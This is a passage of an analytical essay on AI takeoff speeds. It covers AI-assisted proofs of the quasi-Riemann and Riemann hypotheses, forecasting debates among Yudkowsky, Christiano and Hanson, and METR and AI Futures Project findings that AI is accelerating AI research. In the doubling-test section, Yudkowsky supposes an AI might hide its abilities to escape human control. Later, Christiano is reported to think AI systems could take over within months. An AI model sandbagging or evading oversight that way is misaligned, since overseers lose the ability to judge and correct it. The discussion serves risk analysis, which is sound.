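OpenAI's model did this by putting the total into a large family of similar totals. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes the steps. The model worked in a number system that includes √−3 and multiplied each μ(*n*) by a sextic residue symbol, which depends on *n* and a second number *u* and is usually one of the six sixth roots of 1. Each *u* gives a different total. When *u* is the sixth power of a prime, nearly all the symbols equal 1, so the result is almost a copy of the original total. Suppose *K*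 members of the family are near-copies of size *A*, and the squares of all the totals add up to *B*. Then *KA*² can't exceed *B*, so

*A* ≤ √(*B*/*K*).

A good enough bound on the whole family therefore limits the one total that matters.

To get that bound, the model used a standard technique called Poisson summation, which turned the symbols into Gauss sums (sums of points spaced evenly around a circle, weighted by residue symbols). A known identity then absorbed the μ(*n*) and left cubic Gauss sums. These are the coefficients of a cubic theta function, whose symmetry turns the sextic symbols into quadratic ones, with values of +1, −1 or 0. A strong inequality for quadratic symbols, called a large sieve, limits their total size across a family. The general inequality for sextic symbols would have been too weak.

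| Component | Source | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Link between μ(*n*) and zeros | Littlewood | Turns a bound on the total into a region without zeros |
| Cubic theta function | Kubota and Patterson, 1977 | Changes sextic symbols into quadratic ones |
| Recursive method for large sieves | Heath-Brown, 1995 | Helps bound the family |
| Detailed formulas for the theta function | Dunn and Radziwiłł, 2021 | Make its symmetry usable |
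| Large sieve for quadratic symbols | Goldmakher and Louvel | Bounds the family |

Xie found no earlier use of such theta functions to bound sums of μ(*n*), and classed the proof as a combination "leaning new".

### Five years with the parts in print

Dunn and Radziwiłł had built their tools for a different problem. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer noticed an apparent bias in cubic Gauss sums, which later computations seemed to refute. Samuel Patterson explained both findings and in 1978 conjectured how large the bias is for prime numbers (Quanta Magazine, 2022). Dunn and Radziwiłł settled the question in a paper they posted in September 2021. According to the University of Illinois, they succeeded only after discovering that a widely expected improvement to the cubic large sieve was impossible.

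That discovery also helps explain why people had missed the later proof. The cubic sieve was the obvious tool for a family like this one, but it can't be made strong enough. The model avoided this limit by changing the symbols before applying a sieve. Dunn called this use of the tools "unexpected" in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*.

If the 2021 formulas were the last missing component, the proof could have been assembled five years earlier. This fits poorly with Christiano's argument that competition uses up the easy gains, since few problems offer more fame. Many people worked on the problem, but probably few tried this route, because theta functions of this kind are a specialised subject and most people studying the zeta function had no obvious reason to learn it. Still, five years is a small part of the 167 since Riemann posed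 the problem, and for most of that time some of the components didn't exist.

Once people knew which ideas to combine, they quickly began replacing some of them. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) used quartic Gauss sums instead of cubic ones, which made the proof much shorter, although its boundary is only 599/600. Six days after OpenAI's release, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) extended the result to the zeta functions of all number fields, with a boundary of 1 − 1/6000. The AI system AxiomProver generated and checked the proofs. The hardest part was formalizing existing work on metaplectic forms, the wider class that includes the cubic theta function, so that Lean could check it.

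Other researchers improved the boundary itself. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) kept OpenAI's main formulas and moved the boundary below 7/8, using an AI programming agent to help search for better bounds. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) reports that Thorner and a co-author had improved the boundary for number fields to 1 − 1/32, and uses the new result to strengthen its own theorems. So a large advance became a component within weeks, and smaller improvements followed, as often happened after the jumps AI Impacts studied.

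### The proof of the full hypothesis

According to Antipov, specialists in October saw no clear way to get from 7/8 to 1/2. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a wider class of functions. They released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code, totalling about 17 million lines.

Mathematicians confirmed the proof much faster than they could have read it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all the files had compiled by the next day and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker accepted all 1.48 million declarations the theorems rely on. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem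 is true".

The proof does have a recognisable ancestor. Around 1940 André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and Stepanov later found a more elementary method. To limit the number of solutions of an equation, *N*, Stepanov constructed an auxiliary function of degree *D* that vanishes to order *m* at every solution. Counted with multiplicity, such a function has at most *D* zeros, so

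*N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

If a function of degree 1,000 vanishes to order 10 at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Vanishing to a high order means several of the function's derivatives are also zero. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so Stepanov's method didn't carry over to the original hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude found that a chain of theta lifts could substitute for a higher order of vanishing, because it has a similar effect. Each lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Alpöge had started by trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of which was new. He was astonished when Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

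*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes, and it holds throughout certain ranges that occur arbitrarily far out. The first step shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would violate the bound. The second uses the function's symmetry to rule out zeros with real part less than 1/2. Besides theta lifts, the estimate uses Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, both long-established subjects in number theory.

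People understand the estimate better than they did, but not completely. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, with a compact edition of 76,000. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation of everything except the central arithmetic bound.

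It is therefore too early to call the full proof a recombination. Most of the subjects it uses are old, but the idea from the simpler setting and the very long chain of lifts appear to be new, and they matter most in the part of the proof that people understand least. The quasi-Riemann proof is much better evidence that a breakthrough can consist of known parts.

### The other results in the release

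Xie also examined 37 other groups of results from OpenAI's release, chosen because the problems were prominent. Of the 38 groups, Xie classed 20 at least partly as combinations, nine of them with no other label. Xie classed another 17 as new in some way, without mentioning combination, and one as incremental. An AI system did the first reading and the literature searches, and Xie treats the verdicts as provisional.

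A "new" verdict can still be consistent with recombination, because Xie uses the word for any construction or plan of proof without a known precedent, even if its parts are classical. In the proof that Thompson's group *F* is not amenable (a long-standing question in algebra), the model applied a 1983 theorem about maps that move every point by at least a fixed distance in an unfamiliar setting. For the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, it built a device for which Xie found no precedent.

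None of the 38 groups introduced a new foundational theory comparable to the major ones of twentieth-century mathematics. This is some evidence that AI had so far been better at using existing theories than at creating new ones. However, three weeks of reading after the release is a short time to recognise such a theory, and mathematicians often see a theory's importance only after others have used it.

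Some of the new devices have already become components. Xie reports using a lemma from one of OpenAI's proofs about three-layer circuits to get a result for circuits of any fixed depth.

### Spanning trees and elliptic curves

On 23 November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in a number of steps proportional to the network's size. For decades, people had sought a method that could guarantee this without random choices. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

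This shows who had the ideas, but not whether those ideas combined older ones. The result also advances theory much more than performance. An algorithm from 2000 already came within a factor of about five for any network people could build, so users would hardly notice the difference.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank, by contrast, produced new results from an old idea. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, using a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Between 2006 and 2024, the record had risen only from 28 to 29. The searches didn't settle whether ranks have an upper limit, which is the question mathematicians most want to answer.

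### Searching through combinations

A system that has learned from most of the published literature can consider combinations that no single person would. Suppose a field has 2,000 techniques and an expert knows 100 of them well. The expert can form 161,700 sets of three, about one in 8,200 of the 1.3 billion possible. Adding experts helps less than one might expect, because people in the same speciality tend to know the same techniques.

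No system can test all 1.3 billion sets, so an AI also needs some judgement about which ones are promising. The quasi-Riemann proof suggests that AI has this judgement at least sometimes, but the published proofs don't show how often that judgement fails.

If many workable combinations of known methods remain untried, search that takes little effort could find them in a burst. Suppose 1,000 important results are within reach of known methods, and new methods bring another 20 within reach each year. A system that cleared the backlog in two years would average 520 results a year over that period, then drop to 20 a year. Extrapolating from the first two years would therefore greatly overestimate later progress. The drop would be smaller if the results supplied many new components, as the quasi-Riemann proof has begun to do.

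Automatic checking matters as much as the search. If each attempt costs *g* to generate and *t* to test, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is

(*g* + *t*)/*p*.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 works and each costs $100 to generate. If a proof checker can test each attempt for $10, a success costs $110,000 on average. If each test is a laboratory experiment that costs $1 million, a success costs about $1 billion, and it would cost almost as much even if generating the attempts were free.

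Checking also eliminates bad proofs. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in a separate 940-page manuscript. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean, found 293 false statements, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

Most engineering has no such checker. A bridge or a drug has to work in the physical world, so somebody has to make it and wait to see whether it does. Even for software, people must first specify what the program should do, as the xv6 proof showed. This was not a difficulty for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's library already contained an agreed statement of it.

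Yudkowsky thinks the success will spread beyond mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his comment that, only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. He argued that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

Ideas in AI research are harder to test than proofs but easier to test than bridges. A computer can score a new training method without human help, but each test takes computing power, and a small test can mislead researchers about how the method will perform at a larger scale, as it could have with the transformer. Checking a proof in Lean, by contrast, gives the same result on a larger computer.

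## What each view implies for forecasts of sudden AI progress

If AI advances through many small improvements, forecasters can extrapolate from past results. Extrapolation is less reliable if AI still lacks a key idea, or if known parts will do little until somebody combines them correctly.

| | Many small parts | A few key ideas | Known parts that combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | Reliable where many people are competing | Reliable until somebody finds the missing idea | Reliable until the last part arrives |
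| Warning | Years of increasingly useful AI | Possibly none | Some, for people watching the missing part |
| One developer's lead | Small | Possibly decisive | Large at first, then short once rivals know what to combine |
| Economy before AI surpasses people | Changes enormously | May hardly change | Depends on how useful the incomplete versions are |

Hanson expects small leads because developers share so much, and Christiano expects them because rivals invest in anything that looks valuable. But even a short lead matters a lot when progress is fast. If research sped up tenfold, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

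### Christiano's doubling test

World output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects it to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and to double in eight years before it doubles in two. Yudkowsky thinks output could still be growing at about 5% a year when AI surpasses people and takes control.

Output has rarely doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. AI Impacts found one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, although estimates of output that long ago are very rough. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was gradual. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction a 69% chance, about four points lower than before his debate with Yudkowsky.

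AI could fail the test even if it improved steadily. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might produce very little of the world's output until shortly before it produced most of it. One reply to the essay worked through the case in which AI can substitute perfectly for people. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, AI produces *A*, and AI's output grows by a factor of *g* each year. Total output doubles in one year once

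100 + *gA* = 2(100 + *A*), or *A* = 100/(*g* − 2).

If AI's output triples every year, the one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces 100 units, as much as people do. The total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier AI produced only about 1 unit, so the total had already roughly doubled, and a little growth in human output would be enough to pass the test. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces 12.5 units. Total output has risen by only about 12.5% in the previous four years, so the test fails, even though AI's output has grown by the same factor every year.

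Yudkowsky has other reasons to expect a failure. Regulators may keep AI out of cars and medicine for years after it is good enough, and an AI that wanted to escape human control might hide its abilities until it could succeed. In either case, AI could do more than economic output showed. The test is therefore a poor way to check whether AI's abilities improve smoothly, though it works well for checking whether the economy will change before AI surpasses people.

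Christiano offered to make similar forecasts about AI's earnings, the jobs it does or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky answered that forecasters can't tell from the smooth measures when the important abilities will arrive. Someone could predict a language model's error rate in 2027 quite accurately without knowing what error rate would let it design a new weapon. This seriously limits trend forecasts, but less so as more benchmarks measure real work directly.

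### Starting from past technologies

Sempere's survey of 50 technologies provides a starting estimate of how likely AI is to jump. Between 8% and 24% of technologies ever have a big jump, depending on how strictly one counts, and those that do have about a 1% chance of it each year. Over five years, this gives

0.08 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.4%  and  0.24 × 0.01 × 5 = 1.2%.

These figures are for a forecaster who knows nothing else about the technology. They also assume that the chance depends on calendar time. If it depends instead on the amount of research, and AI research now moves twice as fast as before, five years contain ten years' worth of research and the range becomes 0.8% to 2.4%. That is still low, so anyone who gives a sudden jump a 30% chance needs strong reasons to think AI is unusual.

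AI Impacts reviewed the reasons people had offered for expecting sudden AI progress and found none convincing, though it considered the question open. Several of its replies to those reasons look different in 2026.

One reason to expect sudden AI progress is that intelligence might be simple enough for researchers to find in one step. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and few caused large jumps. It would take the argument more seriously if somebody showed that intelligence is unusually simple and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. The transformer is a partial test, since it was a fairly simple change that proved extremely valuable. But most of its advantage seems to have appeared gradually, as developers trained larger models.

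Another reason to expect sudden progress is spare hardware. Developers need much more computing power to find and train a good design than to run it, so whoever succeeds could immediately run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replied that this is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but those machines already have a slightly worse one. Copying can therefore make an existing jump much larger but can't start one. This seems right, although the larger jump would still matter a great deal to the developer's rivals.

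Besides pointing out that evolution was not selecting for science, AI Impacts gave two replies to the argument from the human precedent. First, humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language and other ways of sharing knowledge. Second, if making a brain bigger brings outsized gains, AI developers should be using enormous amounts of hardware long before their systems reach human ability, which leaves less room for a sudden gain from adding more. Developers have since started using enormous amounts of hardware.

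Thresholds could also turn steady technical progress into a sudden gain in value. AI Impacts argues that if a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets travelled faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they jumped in power for their weight but not clearly in cost. But the argument requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is. AI developers don't know which level of ability would let a system run a research laboratory, so they can't spend exactly enough to reach it.

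AI Impacts had not investigated AlphaZero, but said it would expect more jumps in AI if recent progress included a substantial one on a measure people had already worked on. Go programs mostly met that condition, with a lead of about ten years by Christiano's own estimate, though earlier programmers had little money. By its own standard, AI Impacts should therefore expect somewhat more jumps in AI, but the much smaller jump in chess is a reason not to raise its estimate far.

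On the remaining argument, self-improvement, AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. It said it could change its mind if quantitative evidence pointed to an unusually fast and lasting loop in AI. Such evidence began to appear in 2026.

### Counting missing insights

A forecaster can estimate how many discoveries AI still needs instead of extending a trend. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky put the number at about ten, with perhaps only one or two really important. Hanson thought that the sizes of insights roughly follow a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones, and that AI would need a great many of the small ones.

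The number of insights still needed for a breakthrough affects how precisely anyone can predict its date. If insights arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the wait for *n* of them averages *n*/*r* years, with a standard deviation of √*n*/*r* years.

| Insights needed | Average rate | Average wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One every two years | 20 years | 6.3 years |
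| 1,000 | 50 a year | 20 years | 0.6 years |

The average expected date is the same whether a breakthrough depends on ten large insights or many small ones, but the date is ten times less certain with ten large insights. If only one large insight is missing, it could come next month or in five years. In practice the uncertainty is even greater, because nobody knows how many insights are missing until the system works.

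Trends are least useful for forecasting when a system does nothing until its last part is in place. Suppose AI needs ten parts. If each part doubled performance, forecasters could extrapolate from the first few doublings. If performance stayed at zero until all ten were in place, the graph would be flat and then jump. Someone with a complete list of parts could see that nine were finished, but AI researchers have no such list. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be an example, since it would seem unimpressive until it was close to surpassing people. Progress in language models would not show how near it was.

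People can also miss the importance of a trend they can see. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose intelligence triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, society changes completely.

### Fast progress without a leap

Yudkowsky expects the largest break with past trends to come when AI starts improving AI, which he compares to a nuclear reactor crossing its threshold. Christiano answers that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it, so research will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but thinks the time between the two could be only a month or an hour.

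*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* sides mostly with Christiano here, because AI tools were already helping researchers to program in 2022. A simple calculation shows how gradual automation could still lead to extreme speed. If AI does a fraction *s* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*).

Automating half the work of research doubles its speed, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. The last few percentage points matter far more than the first fifty, although no single one of them requires a breakthrough. By the same formula, if experiments that nobody can speed up take 20% of the time, research can never go more than five times as fast, however good the AI is.

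The researcher Tom Davidson built a much more detailed model of this process. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he predicts AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year. It compares this progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

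The best evidence that the feedback has begun is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

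### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

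All of the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI that a company would rely on entirely rather than employ the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost all tasks before 2028.

They used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher would arrive.

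| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. All of the methods assume that existing trends will continue or accelerate, and none requires an undiscovered idea. Some of the most dramatic forecasts of 2026 therefore depend on performance continuity.

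They also depend heavily on one redacted report about one company. If the total speed-up were 1.4 times and AI again accounted for 80% of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3 times. That would still be a real effect, but a less surprising one given the group's earlier models.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can shift the date a lot. He reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's belief in continuous progress therefore no longer implies a long wait.

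Incremental progress doesn't guarantee a clear warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, the warning was ambiguous even to people with access to private data, and outsiders learned of it almost four months later.

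### How earlier forecasts turned out

Go is the clearest case of a jump that surprised experts. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a program might need another ten years to beat a top player. AlphaGo did it in 2016, about nine years ahead of the earlier trend. Even after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, Lee Sedol expected to win their match 5–0 or 4–1. He could study only the October games, and the program had gained about 600 Elo points since then.

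Recent forecasting errors have mostly been about speed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done well. These results aren't evidence for sudden jumps over smooth progress, because forecasters can easily underestimate smooth progress that is accelerating.

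The AI Futures Project has been too optimistic about benchmarks and too pessimistic about what AI at a given level would do for research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by November they estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

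AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's August forecasts were slightly earlier again. When revisions keep going the same way, forecasters are probably reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz criticizes the November changes for this reason, arguing that people should have believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

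*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013. It judges Hanson's record a little better.

| Question | Whose prediction did better |
|---|---|
| Would a huge database of hand-written facts be a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
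| Would improvements to one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had accumulated? | Unclear, leaning towards Hanson, who said yes |

Yudkowsky's largest error was his guess that a mind about as intelligent as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. Readers disputed some of the scores. One pointed out that developers mostly train new language models from scratch, which would be surprising if systems could easily share what they had learned. The same reader gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage for expecting very general AI designs, and Hanson one for expecting large, expensive projects that sell their output to the world.

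The comparison covers only the years before AI was doing much AI research, so it is good evidence about how developers got this far. It is much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's main prediction, which is about what happens afterwards.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question to bet on, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score. The result favours Yudkowsky slightly, but both had considered it unlikely, and a faster gradual trend would explain it as well as a sudden jump would.

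### Preparing for either case

If progress is gradual, developers can test safety methods on AI systems slightly weaker than people and learn from failures, and governments have time to respond. No single developer will control the outcome, so laws and agreements between companies matter a great deal. If one system suddenly surpasses people, its developer must already have working safety methods, without having tried them on anything similar, and might be the only developer whose decisions matter.

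Gradual progress isn't necessarily safer. Several powerful AI systems might exist at once, and a safe one would have to compete with others whose developers had taken fewer precautions. The world could also change so much that plans made at the start no longer applied. A careful developer couldn't count on keeping its lead either, since Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the trained model itself.

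If the danger lies in combining known methods, safety researchers could list promising ones that nobody has yet tried together and test the combinations before a competitor does. Small tests might still miss a combination that works only at large scale. Publishing the list would also help anyone who wanted to build a dangerous system.

These preparations compete for people and money, but they have different deadlines. Safety methods for a sudden jump must be ready before it happens, whereas a government can still improve its rules during a gradual takeoff. That is a reason to start the technical work early even if a jump is unlikely. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would provide more time for both. Mowshowitz argues that an adequate plan must work whether superintelligence arrives as early as 2027 or takes longer.
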